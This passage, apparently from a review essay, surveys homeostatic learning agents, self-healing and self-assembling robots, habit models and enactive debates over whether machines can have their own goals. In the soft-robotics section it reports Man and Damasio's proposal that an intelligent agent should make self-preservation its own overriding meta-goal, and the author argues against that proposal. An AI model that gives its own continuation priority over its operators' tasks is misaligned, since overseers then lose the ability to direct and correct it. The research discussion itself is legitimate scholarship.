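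*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), a more recent study, shows why such comparisons matter. Its networks disabled or replaced their own components, observed the effects and learned to predict what further changes would do. To check that the networks were learning about their own structure, Tomaszewski kept the same evidence but shuffled which effect belonged to which change. The average prediction error was 0.014 with the correct pairing and 0.074 with the shuffled one, so accurate prediction clearly depended on the pairing.

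The same check would work for the classifier. If Man and colleagues reshuffled the effects of the digits at every step, the network could no longer predict a digit's effect by reading it correctly. If it still did just as well, accurate reading could not explain its success.

Tomaszewski also compared the self-predicting networks with simpler methods. Using the predictions to choose changes worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than using a direct record of past results. In related experiments on repairing networks, the learned predictions beat a direct search with the same budget on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with a different type of network, the advantage was about zero. Fashion-MNIST is one of the two datasets on which Man and colleagues tested their classifier, so their classifier's advantage might also disappear on harder images.

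### Losing the ability to learn

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the classifier experiment or results from the missing control. Researchers have mostly built on the idea. For example, *Emotional regulation improves deep learning-based image classification* (2026) suggests combining a homeostatic process like Man and Damasio's with a classifier whose associations between images and emotions are fixed in advance.

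Damasio has since helped to set out a stricter definition of vulnerability. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how much changes in an agent's policy, sensors or means of acting increase the agent's chance of entering a "terminal state", from which it cannot recover. The paper cites the classifier as research into the benefits of vulnerability, but the classifier has no terminal state and so does not meet the paper's definition.

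The classifier would survive even a learning rate of zero. It would keep all its parameters and go on labelling images as well as before, as long as the labels stayed the same. Losing the ability to learn is harmful here only because the experimenters keep changing the labels. Keeping the ability to learn and keeping what one has learned are different goals, and in this experiment they conflict.

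Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest several ways to make a simulated agent's learning depend on its condition, such as tying its learning rate to its energy or stress. Suppose a forager learned more slowly when hungry, and its food kept moving to new places. The forager would be vulnerable in the full sense, because if it let itself get too hungry, it would be slower to learn where the food had gone and would grow hungrier still, which could kill it.

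The supplied labels would also be gone, although the programmer would still choose how hunger affected learning. *Learning Beyond Optimization* (2026) goes further and proposes learning with no explicit objective. A network's structure changes when internal stress has built up, and this stress reflects failures such as freezing or getting trapped in a small part of its possible activity. The designer doesn't have to specify a task but still has to specify which patterns of activity count as failures.

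Christov-Moore and colleagues also propose letting the material that stores an agent's policy degrade unless the agent works to prevent it. The agent would have to act to keep what it had learned, which neither the foragers nor the classifier had to do. In a simulation the programmer would still choose the rate of decay, whereas a real memory chip wears out whatever the programmer chooses.

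## Robots, soft materials and physical vulnerability

A physical robot can overheat, tear or run out of charge even if no programmer wrote a rule for it. This seems to answer part of the complaint about simulated agents, whose bodies fail only in the ways their code specifies. In 2019 Man and Damasio proposed building robots that would have to look after a damageable body. Some of the components they had in mind now exist, but nobody seems to have combined them in one machine.

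### From "whose goals?" to a soft body

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* starts from the common view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio reply that this leaves a crucial question open: "whose goals?" In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) quotes them also asking whether an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders so short-sightedly that it endangers itself and can't carry out later ones. Sims imagines a network that recognizes threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to keep its own body from being bitten.

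Man and Damasio conclude that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal", a goal above its particular tasks. Homeostasis already gives living things such a goal, and in animals with minds, feelings reflect how well homeostasis is going and help guide behaviour.

A robot would also need a body worth regulating. According to Science News, people now keep a robot's wires connected and its temperature suitable, so it doesn't need to look after itself. A robot with a soft skin full of sensors could detect a cut that threatened the parts underneath and start a repair. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would connect these internal states to the outside world. A network can already learn which lip movements go with which speech sounds, and a soft robot might similarly learn to associate broken glass with cuts.

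Man and Damasio suggest that such machines would have equivalents of feelings, work better in a range of environments, and help researchers study consciousness. These are predictions about a proposed class of machines, not results from one they had built.

The argument from "whose goals?" to self-preservation is weaker than it looks. If a robot wrecks itself and can't carry out later orders, that is a problem for whoever gives the orders. With a high enough discount factor, the scrap robot would learn to charge its battery even if its owner rewarded it only for collecting scrap, because it can't collect any with a flat battery. It would be looking after itself in order to collect scrap. Making self-preservation its top goal would change its priorities, but a designer would still have chosen those priorities.

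The soft body is presumably meant to give the robot needs that no one specified. But a thing can be easy to damage, as a rubber glove is, without having any tendency to avoid damage. The proposal therefore needs both the fragile body and a learner whose behaviour depends on the body's condition.

### Damage the robot can do something about

A metal robot is vulnerable too. The heat produced in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the current, and the motor sheds heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air. The owner can edit the robot's set point, but that doesn't change how the motor heats and cools. If the scrap robot's motor settles at 20°C above the air under a light load, a heavy load that doubles the current will make it settle at about 80°C above the air. On a 20°C day, the motor will reach about 100°C instead of 40°C.

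A soft robot can also be damaged in many smaller ways. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that soft mechanisms may be easier to damage than conventional ones and have shorter working lives. This vulnerability is useful to a homeostatic learner only if some of the damage is reversible. Suppose the scrap robot has a rubber gripper that can tear but not mend, and its drive includes the total length of the tears. Each new tear brings a negative reward, and the robot can never earn a positive one by reducing the damage. It might learn to be careful or to stop using the gripper, but it could never learn to recover in the way a hungry animal learns to eat.

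Self-healing materials make recovery possible, but many need a trigger, such as heat, before they mend. *Toward Autonomous Self‐Healing in Soft Robotics* notes that extra healing components use energy and add weight, which is a serious problem for a robot without a power cable. The robot can therefore learn when a repair is worth the energy. If a tear adds 8 to the scrap robot's drive, and closing it takes 3 points of charge from a battery already below its set point, the repair earns a reward of 5. If the designer counts the same tear as 2, the repair earns −1 and the robot is better off leaving the tear open.

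According to the same review, materials that heal without a trigger, or with help from water, sunlight or air, should reduce the energy needed for healing. They would also leave the robot with fewer decisions to make. A mouse doesn't have to learn how to heal its skin, but it still has to find the food that the new skin is made from.

### A real robot, but no soft one

Yoshida describes an interest in robots "with motivation grounded in their own bodies" on a personal website, *Verum factum*. In 2024 Yoshida, Hoshinori Kanazawa and Yasuo Kuniyoshi applied homeostatic reinforcement learning outside simulation in *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*. Yoshida and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the method is robust and can work in real-world systems.

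That matters for engineering, because a policy that works in a simulator can easily fail on hardware. How much we can learn about stakes from a robot of this kind depends on what it regulates and where it learns. If a real robot regulates a "hunger" number that is stored in its memory and unconnected to its battery, its need is no more physical than the four-legged forager's. If its trainers developed the policy in a simulator and then copied it to the robot, only simulated failures shaped the policy, and real ones won't change it unless the robot keeps learning.

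Training in simulation is more practical than training a physical robot. The four-legged forager died many times while it was learning, and a laboratory would need many physical robots to repeat that process. Learning from failure usually takes many failures, which conflicts with having a body for which failure is serious. Self-healing materials might ease this conflict, because a robot that could mend would survive more of its mistakes.

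Seven years after Man and Damasio's proposal, no one appears to have reported building a soft robot that learns from homeostatic reward. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), a review of AI systems that handle images as well as text, credits soft robotics with recent progress on "interoceptive hardware". But the example it cites is the study in which Yoshida's team trained purely simulated agents in two benchmark environments.

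Aalto University's *A life-inspired system dynamically adjusts to its environment* describes a hydrogel, a soft, water-rich material, that keeps its temperature steady through a feedback loop driven by light. The gel maintains homeostasis without a computer, but it doesn't learn to do so any better. In a doctoral thesis on soft robots, Picella (2026) builds air-powered circuits that carry out instructions such as "if" and "else" without electronics, and proposes powering such robots with a fluid that boils at a low temperature.

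The agent in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* behaves more like an animal. It uses a model of neural activity to reproduce how desert lizards regulate themselves, balancing the need for a suitable temperature against needs for energy, water, security and mating. It did better than a comparison agent without interoception. The researchers also made a "cautious" version by giving security priority over the other needs, which shows that the design is flexible and that they could change the agent's priorities.

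Most work on learning in soft robots has aims other than homeostasis. MIT's *A neural blueprint for human-like intelligence in soft robots* is about controllers that can cope with a gust of wind, a shift in weight or a minor hardware fault so that the robot can keep performing its task. Such a robot might adapt very well to a damaged limb without doing anything to protect it.

Robots probably already have the sensors that homeostatic learning needs. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* notes that they already monitor their batteries, motor temperature, wear and damage. It reports a proposal to let these readings influence how a robot learns and decides, instead of just triggering fixed responses. Sungwoo Lee, the proposal's first author, plans to study how damage to an agent's body changes its attention and planning.

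*Interoceptive machine framework* similarly distinguishes interoception from telemetry, which is data that a machine merely records. On this view, a strain gauge in a robot's arm counts as interoceptive only if its readings help determine what the robot does. The framework suggests, for example, that a robot in poor condition could stick to actions already known to be safe or try more new ones to find a remedy. Both responses have parallels in animals, and the designer has to choose between them.

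According to the framework, its homeostatic cost may also stop task success from making up for serious internal trouble. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough task reward could still outweigh the cost. To guarantee it, the designer would need a hard limit or a cost that no task reward could outweigh.

### Robots that take in new parts

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes perhaps the most striking example of robots that depend on material from outside. The robots consist of bars called Truss Links, each with its own battery and a magnetic connector at either end. A bar weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. On its own, it can only crawl forwards and backwards.

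In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a gentle slope. It covered less ground in each crawling cycle, but each cycle took 16 seconds instead of 36. In another demonstration, a robot of this shape dropped a dead link and replaced it with one it had picked up.

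Wyder and colleagues call this metabolism if the robot grows using its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components, and if the outside world supplies only energy and robot parts. The dependence is physical, because a link with a dead battery only adds weight, and the robot regains its abilities only by attaching another link.

None of the physical robots learned, however. In every physical experiment, an operator controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-written sequence of movements. A person therefore decided that the robot should shed its dead link. The researchers also built the 3.9-metre course, including the ledge and the obstacle that helped the diamond fold. The robots show that a machine can replace parts of its own body, but they had no policy that could come to depend on doing so.

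An obvious addition would be a learner. The number of working links could be a regulated variable, and the robot would earn reward for replacing a failed link. It would earn just as much for taking a link from another robot, which Man and Damasio's rule about empathy would presumably have to prevent. A policy trained only in simulation might also choose the wrong body. In simulation the triangle crawled slightly faster than the tetrahedron, but on real carpet it was less than a quarter as fast.

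### Sims on self-concern

Sims offers a more demanding test for such machines, based on *self-concern*, defined as a system's tendency, after a disturbance, to bring about states that let it keep maintaining itself. Self-concern doesn't require beliefs, desires or self-awareness. The systems in an ageing body can gradually lose this tendency even while the person cares as much as ever about staying alive.

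On this definition, a robot that returns to its dock to recharge has self-concern only if the charge supports some self-maintenance. Sims argues that three features are necessary but not sufficient for self-concern in living things, and hopes engineers can learn from them.

One is control over the flow of energy. A living system gets resources and directs their use, making its own materials and keeping its organization while those materials are constantly replaced. The scrap robot gets resources, but none of its charge goes into rebuilding its wheels or wiring. The Truss Links can replace a part but can't make one, so their metabolism depends on a supply of finished links.

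Another condition is that the body's surface carries information about the outside world and the body at the same time. Engineers are closest to meeting this condition. When something presses into a sensor-filled skin, the robot can detect both the object and the strain on its skin from the same reading.

The remaining feature is what Sims calls common fate. Living things have parts within parts, such as cells within organs, which support one another over different timescales and to some degree survive or perish together. A mouse's liver dies soon after its heart stops, but a flat battery doesn't damage the scrap robot's wheels. The fates of the Truss Links are even less connected, because each link has its own battery, and a link from a robot that has fallen apart can go straight into another.

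This is a problem for anyone who wants to build such a machine. Engineers have good reason to keep a robot's parts independent of one another, since that makes the robot easy to repair. A robot whose motors decayed whenever its battery ran low would come closer to Sims's description but would be worse for almost any purpose.

Sims allows that processes with a similar function to biological ones might be enough, but it is hard to say how similar they would have to be. A robot that swapped its own worn parts for spares would do some of what a body does when it replaces cells, but the factory that made the spares would do most of it. Sims also observes that existing approaches, including homeostatic reinforcement learning, use homeostasis to drive behaviour but don't directly address self-concern.

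### Three ways to fail

The differences between these machines are easiest to see when they fail, so the table compares a failure in a simulation with two that can happen to a physical robot. An actuator is any part that produces movement, such as a motor or an inflatable rubber muscle.

| Failure | What the agent loses | Who restores it | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated energy count reaches zero | The rest of the episode, if the rules say so | The simulator | None, or an improvement if training continues |
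| A battery goes flat | The ability to act, until it has charge again | Usually a person with a charger | Saved parameters survive, but unsaved learning may not |
| An actuator tears or burns out | Part of the body, and the movements that relied on it | A technician, or sometimes the material itself | The parameters survive but no longer fit the body |

In a simulation, a resource level of zero is fatal only if the programmer makes it so. Laurencon and colleagues' agent, for example, fell below zero and recovered. A robot with a flat battery stops without any such rule, because its motors need current. But recharging reverses nearly all of the loss, as the scrap robot's year in storage showed, whereas feeding can't revive a mouse that has starved to death. Running flat is at least a loss of ability that nobody had to program, though whether it counts as failure by the robot's own standard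 is disputed.

A flat battery can do lasting harm in two ways. First, draining a lithium battery too far can permanently reduce its capacity, so a robot that often left charging too late would have less and less time to reach the dock. This is the kind of vulnerability Yoshida and Man describe, and it comes from the battery's chemistry. Second, if the robot learns on board and keeps its latest updates in memory that needs power, it will lose whatever it has learned since it last saved its parameters when the battery runs out. Poor regulation would then damage the policy itself, though the owner could prevent this by saving more often.

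A damaged actuator affects the policy differently. Suppose the scrap robot's left motor overheats and afterwards delivers half its former power. To drive straight, the policy still sends the same command to both wheels, but the robot now veers left. The policy's parameters haven't changed, but they no longer suit the robot's body.

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* describes two general ways for a robot to adapt to damage. In control-adaptation, the robot adjusts its policy directly. This can work very well when the task is well defined, but it often relies on the damaged robot still behaving much like the simulation made before the damage. In self-modelling, the robot moves about to learn a new model of how its body responds, which a general-purpose controller then uses. This takes more data but can handle much larger changes.

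A homeostatic learner might learn to compensate for a fault by itself. A robot that veers left takes longer to reach its dock and arrives with less charge, so its reward falls, and learning would gradually favour steering to the right. This would work only if the robot were still learning. If the trainers had frozen its parameters before it left the laboratory, it would keep veering left until somebody noticed and fixed it.

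## Models of habits that last only while they are practised

The scrap robot's policy would survive a year in storage because its memory holds the parameters whether or not the robot uses them. Some researchers in the enactive tradition have built simulated controllers in which a behaviour leaves traces that make the robot likely to repeat it, and the traces fade if the robot does something else. These controllers have no reward and no set points for bodily variables. They come closer to a self-maintaining policy than the homeostatic agents do, but the habits they produce need not benefit the robot.

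### A medium that records movement

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, treat a habit as a pattern of behaviour that becomes more likely each time an agent performs it. They compare habits to trails in grass, which last only while they are used. The model's equivalent of the grass is an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium", a controller that records how a robot has moved in various situations and moves it in similar ways when similar situations return.

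The robot's *sensorimotor state* is the list of its current sensor readings and motor settings, all on a scale from 0 to 1. For a robot with one light sensor and one motor, the state is a point in a square that traces a path as the robot acts. The controller makes records, each with a position p, a velocity v and a weight w. The position is the robot's state when the record was made, and the velocity is how that state was changing. The weight starts at 0 and changes with use.

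How much a record matters depends partly on how close its position is to the robot's current state. The model measures closeness as

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 × distance²))

so d is 1 when the two points coincide, about 0.58 when they are 0.03 apart and almost zero when they are 0.1 apart. A record's influence also depends on its strength, which comes from its weight:

ω = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025w))

A new record has a strength of 1, which can later rise towards 2 or fall towards 0.

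The controller adds records only where existing ones are sparse. It multiplies each record's closeness by its strength, adds up the results, and makes a new record if the total is below 1. A new record has no effect on the motors for its first 10 units of simulated time, because otherwise the robot's latest movements would outweigh its older ones.

### How records survive and fade

The weight of every record changes at the rate

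dw/dt = −1 + 10d

The −1 term makes a record's weight decay steadily, and the 10d term increases it when the robot's state is near the record's position. The weight therefore grows while d is above 0.1, which is when the state is within about 0.054 of that position.

Suppose a robot repeats the same loop every 20 time units. It spends 3 of those units right at record A, so d is 1 then and practically 0 for the rest of the lap. Record A's weight rises by 30 and falls by 20, a net gain of 10 per lap. Record B lies well away from the loop and loses 20 per lap. After 50 laps, A has a weight of 500 and a strength of about 1.55, while B has a weight of −1,000 and a strength of about 0.15. If the robot then strays to a state equally close to both, A will influence it about ten times as much as B. If the robot had spent only 1 unit of each lap at A, A's weight would also have fallen, half as fast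 as B's.

A habit can also outlast the records it began with. When the fading records along a path total less than 1, the controller makes new ones there if the robot is still using the path. In this respect, a habit is a little like a cell, which keeps its form while replacing its molecules.

### How records steer the robot

To set the motors, the controller averages over the records, and each one counts in proportion to its closeness times its strength. A record contributes its velocity, which makes the robot repeat what it did before, and an attraction a, which draws the robot back towards familiar states. The motor settings then change at the rate given by the motor part of

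Σ ωd(v + a) / Σ ωd

The controller has no direct hold on the sensor readings, which change as the robot moves around.

The attraction pulls the robot from its current state towards the record's position, but excludes any part of that pull that runs along the record's velocity. For example, a robot might have two motors, no sensors, and a single record at (0.5, 0.5) with velocity (0, 0.1). If the robot is at (0.47, 0.48), the full pull towards the record is (0.03, 0.02). The controller drops the 0.02 because it runs along the velocity, then adds the remaining (0.03, 0) to the velocity to get (0.03, 0.1). The first motor moves towards the record's value while the second repeats its old movement. Without this subtraction, the attraction would speed the robot up as it approached a record and slow it down as it left.

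Egbert and Barandiaran's *Corrigendum* (2015) corrects a formula that, as printed, subtracted a single number from a vector. The simulations had used the correct version, so the error did not affect the results.

Because of the averaging, a record's strength matters only relative to the strength of other records nearby. Strength also never reaches zero. If all the records in a region had faded to 0.15, they would steer a returning robot exactly as they did when their strength was 1. Egbert and Barandiaran write that habits disappear when something prevents the robot from performing them. In this version of the model, that is certain only if other behaviour has left fresher records in the same region.

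### The habits that formed

In the simplest experiment, the robot could only move along a line with a light on it. For 20 time units, the experimenters drove it back and forth on one side of the light. They then handed control to the medium, and the robot kept moving at about the same pace and over about the same distance. When they put it back at its starting point some time later, it soon returned to the same movement. The medium can't learn every behaviour. For example, it couldn't reproduce a change of rhythm at a particular time, because nothing in the sensorimotor state indicates the time.

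The next robot had two wheels and two light sensors. For 100 time units, a simple controller steered it straight towards the light, towards the light with a wiggle, or away from it. The medium then kept up whichever behaviour it had recorded, including the wiggle. The behaviour lasted well after the records would have become ineffective without visits, even though the experimenters moved the robot to a random place every 50 time units.

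In one experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran filled the medium with 5,000 records from random walks, without any training, then released the robot repeatedly from random places. It fell into repetitive patterns, which they sorted by eye into five kinds. In one, the robot circled the light in a square with rounded corners. All five kept the robot within a fixed range of distances from the light, although the controller contained no reference to distance or light. Other random starting records led to habits that kept the robot away from the light. Some habits ended themselves, as when the robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until it reached a region where other records determined its movement.

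So habits can form without a reward and without anyone choosing them. *[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Gillard, Fix and Dutech, 2022) is a replication of the model, published with code. In a doctoral thesis, Woolford (2023) developed three more simulated models of habits as self-maintaining structures, so the idea no longer depends on one set of equations.

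These robots have few sensors and motors, however, and the method may not scale easily. Suppose a robot returns to a record with an error of 0.01 in every sensor and motor. With two sensors and two motors, it is 0.02 away, and the record gains about 8 per time unit before decay. The four-legged forager had 69 inputs and 8 joints, so the same error would leave it about 0.088 away. The record would then gain less than 0.01 per time unit and fade almost as fast as if the forager had never returned. Egbert and Barandiaran foresee this problem and suggest that other measures of distance, or regularities in the environment, might reduce it.

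### How the senses shape a habit

Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, changed the medium so that disuse destroys a habit. A record now loses all influence when its weight reaches zero. In unfamiliar states, or ones the robot has "forgotten", the motors move at random until some pattern starts to repeat.

They used this version to study how a robot's senses affect the habits it forms. Each robot shared a small arena with a source of light and sound that moved in a circle. "Visual" robots had sensors that responded most when they were near the light and facing it. "Auditory" robots sensed how fast they were approaching or leaving the source, much as a listener can tell from a siren's pitch whether an ambulance is approaching or leaving. The robots were otherwise identical.

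The researchers ran ten robots of each kind and, for each kind, analysed in detail one that had developed a wide variety of habits. Some of the others quickly settled into a single pattern and never left it. The visual robot they analysed followed the light in some of its habits and avoided it in others. One of its habits appeared at around time 250 and then lapsed for about 1,000 time units. The robot then repeated it a few times, which preserved the habit's records until near the end of the run. A habit can therefore survive a long break, but not an indefinite one.

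One visual and one auditory robot both learned to circle the source at about the same distance, but their sensors and motors followed quite different patterns. In a larger comparison of 50 runs with each sense, motor settings were more alike among robots with the same sense than between robots with different senses. Random movement would have produced the same distribution in both groups. The body thus limits which patterns can repeat, even though the controller contains no description of the body.

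This is a real effect of embodiment, but it is different from having a body to look after. Egbert and Barandiaran say plainly that the robot's body is not at stake, and wouldn't be even if they built the robot physically. The robot can instead lose its mapping from sensing to movement. On their account, the habit's own problem is that the robot must keep performing it, and the only norm is whether the habit persists.

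### Robots that rewire themselves when their neurons leave their range

Ezequiel Di Paolo's earlier simulated robots kept a behaviour going in a way closer to Ashby's homeostat. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) described these robots, whose neural networks gave every neuron a range for its activity. Plasticity, the changing of a neuron's connections, switched on only when its activity left that range. Ashby's machine had likewise stepped to a new setting when a magnet swung too far.

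Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to produce robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons in range, then swapped the left and right sides of their visual field. People who wear glasses that do this are clumsy at first but gradually adapt. The robots could no longer approach the lights, and in most cases this pushed their neurons out of range. The connections between the neurons then changed for a long time, until the robots were approaching lights again. The robots also recovered from drastic changes to the sensitivity of their sensors and motors.

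Recovery occurs in most cases but is not guaranteed, because it depends on a link between reaching the light and keeping the neurons stable. Evolution could also produce a robot in which these were independent. If inverted vision made this robot drive away from the light while its neurons stayed in range, nothing would cause it to change its behaviour.

In *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) judge that evolutionary robotics is still far from achieving, or even modelling, autonomy in the strong sense of a system that sets its own laws, though they think it may be the surest route there. In 2008 they strengthened the link between behaviour and stability. They gave each neuron a strong tendency to fall silent without input, so that a robot's neurons would tend to go out of range if it lost the light. They also ran half of the evolutionary tests in the dark,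 where they favoured robots whose neurons did not stay in range.

Each neuron in the 2008 robots has a firing rate between 0 and 1. Its incoming connections change only when that rate is below a threshold γ, at a speed proportional to 1 − (firing rate)/γ. If γ is 0.4, for example, the connections into a neuron firing at 0.1 change at three quarters of their top speed, and those into a neuron firing at 0.5 do not change.

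The researchers evolved robots for 4,000 generations, ten times with the new method and ten times with each of two simpler ones. The new method produced much better light-seekers. The best robot from each of the new method's ten runs was very likely to recover after the researchers swapped its left and right sensors. In one test, a robot adapted to the swap and then adapted again when the sensors went back to normal, which the original robots had not managed.

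Evolution set the threshold γ and the speed and direction of change for each connection, but the connection strengths started at random in every trial and ended up very different from one trial to the next. The robot therefore found its own policy during its lifetime. But the experimenters chose light-seeking as the task and made stability depend on it. If they had rewarded avoiding the light, the same procedure would presumably have produced robots that recovered their ability to avoid it.

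### Disuse and failure

The table compares the approaches by what happens to a policy when the robot stops using it and when the policy stops doing what it used to do.

| Controller | The robot stops using the policy | The policy stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reward, still learning | It stays in memory unless later learning overwrites it | Reward falls and learning changes the policy |
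| Homeostatic reward, parameters fixed | It stays in memory | The robot carries on as before |
| Habit medium, 2022 version | Its records fade and lose all influence | Nothing changes if the robot can still repeat the behaviour |
| Light-seeking robots, 2008 version | In the dark, the connections start to change | The connections change until the neurons are back in range |

A homeostatic learner gives up a behaviour that is no longer rewarded, but it can keep one that it never uses. The habit medium loses whatever the robot stops doing, but it does not distinguish harmful circuits from useful ones. The 2008 robots react to both kinds of change, but only because their designers built them so that losing the light disturbs their neurons. The self-regulating classifier fits neither pattern well, since a failure to regulate its learning rate could stop it from learning without erasing what it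 had already learned.

Egbert and Barandiaran require a self-maintaining behaviour to die out if the agent doesn't perform it, and to strengthen whatever produces it when the agent does. This strengthening can come from reward as well as from repetition. A policy trained on homeostatic reward meets the second requirement while learning continues, but fails the first because unused parameters don't decay.

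The decay in the habit medium is a rule chosen by the designer. The program subtracts 1 from a weight at every unit of time, so the records are precarious in that they run down when the robot stops visiting them. Nothing in the computer's memory wears out when the robot neglects a circuit, and if someone changed the 1 to 0, every habit would last without practice.

Even so, writing this rule is different from writing a set point. The owner of the scrap robot chose 40°C, but nobody chose the square circuit with rounded corners. It came from the random starting records, the robot's body and the position of the light, and its survival then depended on the robot's going round it. The designers decided what makes habits persist or fade, but not which habits would form. I think this is the best reason to take these models seriously as a source of norms, though the norm is a very thin one.

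### Habits and the needs of the body

A habit's persistence and the robot's survival can easily conflict. Suppose the habit medium controlled the scrap robot, and the robot began circling the foot of the ramp. Each lap would strengthen the habit and use up some charge, and the robot might never dock. The habit would eventually end when the battery went flat and the robot could no longer move, but nothing would weaken it before then, because the medium doesn't register charge. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that habits can harm the organism that hosts them, and add that habits can also compete with or support one another. They leave open whether a single habit is enough for genuine agency or whether it requires a network of habits that regulate each other.

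An obvious remedy is to let the body's condition affect which habits last. In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran were already investigating how to favour habits that keep blood sugar within a healthy range, partly with managing diabetes in mind. They deliberately avoided explicit rewards and punishments to see how far the medium, the body and the environment could favour some habits over others.

*Habit-Based Regulation of Essential Variables* (Egbert and Cañamero, 2014) borrows the term "essential variables" from Ashby. Egbert and Barandiaran describe the paper as exploring how a biological system and a system of habits could share their essential variables. If the two shared a variable, a threat to the body could also threaten the habit.

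Another possibility is that evolution makes useful habits more common. Zarco and Egbert (2019), in *Different Forms of Random Motor Activity Scaffold the Formation of Different Habits*, found that changing some of the medium's parameters led to different habits. They suggest that evolution could tune such parameters so that the habits an animal forms tend to keep it alive. Any particular habit could still form without being useful.

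A more direct link would make the decay depend on need. Suppose records faded twice as fast whenever the scrap robot's charge was below 30%. Record A, which the robot visits for 3 of every 20 time units, would gain 10 per lap in a well-charged robot and lose 10 per lap in a poorly charged one. If records vanished at zero weight, a circuit that kept the robot from charging would eventually disappear, and the robot would then move at random and perhaps find its way up the ramp. A circuit that included the dock could last indefinitely. The habit would persist only if the robot practised it and it kept the robot charged, although someone would still have to choose the 30% threshold.

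## Arguments over whether the norms still come from the designer

Someone also has to choose the 30% threshold. Enactive critics think that choosing better numbers, or letting a search algorithm choose them, will never give a robot standards of its own. Their argument is mostly philosophical, and some steps are much stronger than others.

### The case against the robot

Di Paolo has long argued that robots lack something fundamental that organisms have. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned this line of thought into requirements for anyone who wants to build an agent with its own goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

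1. A system has goals of its own only if things can go well or badly for the system itself.
2. Things can go well or badly for the system itself only if its existence depends on its own activity.
3. A robot's existence does not depend on its own activity, because a robot that fails or stops is still the same robot.
4. A robot's goals are therefore its designer's, and adding a "motivation" component does not change that.

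The claim about existence comes from Jonas, who discussed a torpedo that steers itself towards a target. Feedback connects the torpedo's sensing to its movement, but Jonas doubted that the torpedo contained anything that could have a purpose of its own. A feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence", so it can be concerned about whether it continues.

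Most of the argument rests on this claim, which Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote isn't logically necessary. They think a precarious existence is the right kind of thing to ground a meaningful perspective, and they ask readers to judge the idea by how coherent a theory it makes possible. That is a reasonable way to defend a philosophical position, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a system's goals are simply the states it reliably works towards.

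The claim about motivation is easier to assess. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but in their view, saying that it drinks because it wants to avoid thirst is at best a metaphor. They think the inputs only complicate the route from sensors to motors. They make the same objection to "value systems", components that signal whether an action was good or bad. The four-legged forager has both features, since it senses its nutrient levels and its drive function works as a value system.

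Froese and Ziemke are right that an input doesn't create a need, but it can still signal one. A mouse's hunger neurons are also part of a route from sensors to muscles, and they normally fire when its body is short of energy. So the objection to motivation components works only if the robot has no needs for them to signal, and that depends on whether failure endangers the robot.

### What Froese and Ziemke require

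Their main requirement is that a system "must be capable of generating its own systemic identity", which they call *constitutive autonomy*. The standard example is again the cell, whose metabolism builds a membrane that keeps the metabolism's molecules from drifting apart. Together, the metabolism and membrane separate the cell from its surroundings.

The idea goes back to Kant, who noticed that the parts of machines and organisms both exist for the sake of the whole, but only an organism's parts also produce one another. The spring in a watch drives the cogs but does not make them, whereas a tree's leaves make the sugar from which its roots grow, and the roots supply the water the leaves need.

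Constitutive autonomy alone gives a system an all-or-nothing norm, by which any event is fine as long as it isn't fatal. A starving bacterium would be doing as well as a well-fed one until the moment it died. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, *adaptivity*. As an adaptive system nears the limits of its viability, it distinguishes changes that bring it closer to them from changes that move it away, and it acts to turn the harmful changes into helpful ones. Froese and Ziemke hold that a system needs both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity before anything can have meaning for it.

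Homeostatic agents do fairly well on adaptivity, since they learn to act on whether their drive is rising or falling. Froese and Ziemke accept a weak form of adaptivity in which someone outside the system imposes the limits, and they count Di Paolo's light-seeking robots as examples. The four-legged forager, whose limits Yoshida and colleagues chose, seems to be another.

Constitutive autonomy is much harder. Froese and Ziemke point out that ordinary homeostasis protects only certain variables, not the mechanism that regulates them. The scrap robot, for example, keeps its charge near 80% but does nothing to maintain the chip that stores its policy. A cell also rebuilds its own regulating machinery. Froese and Ziemke expect a machine that does this to be more robust than one that regulates a few chosen variables, and engineers could test this if they managed to build one.

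### Evaluating behaviour and choosing the criteria

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has accepted part of the enactive criticism. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate the question of whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the criteria for success come from the agent. The table gives their answers for several kinds of system.

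| System | How it evaluates its behaviour | Where the criteria come from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | It doesn't, because people supply the right answers | The labels |
| Classical planning | It checks whether fixed conditions hold | The designer's goal |
| Feedback control | It measures its present distance from a target | The designer's target |
| Reinforcement learning | It learns how good its behaviour was from the consequences | The designer's reward function |

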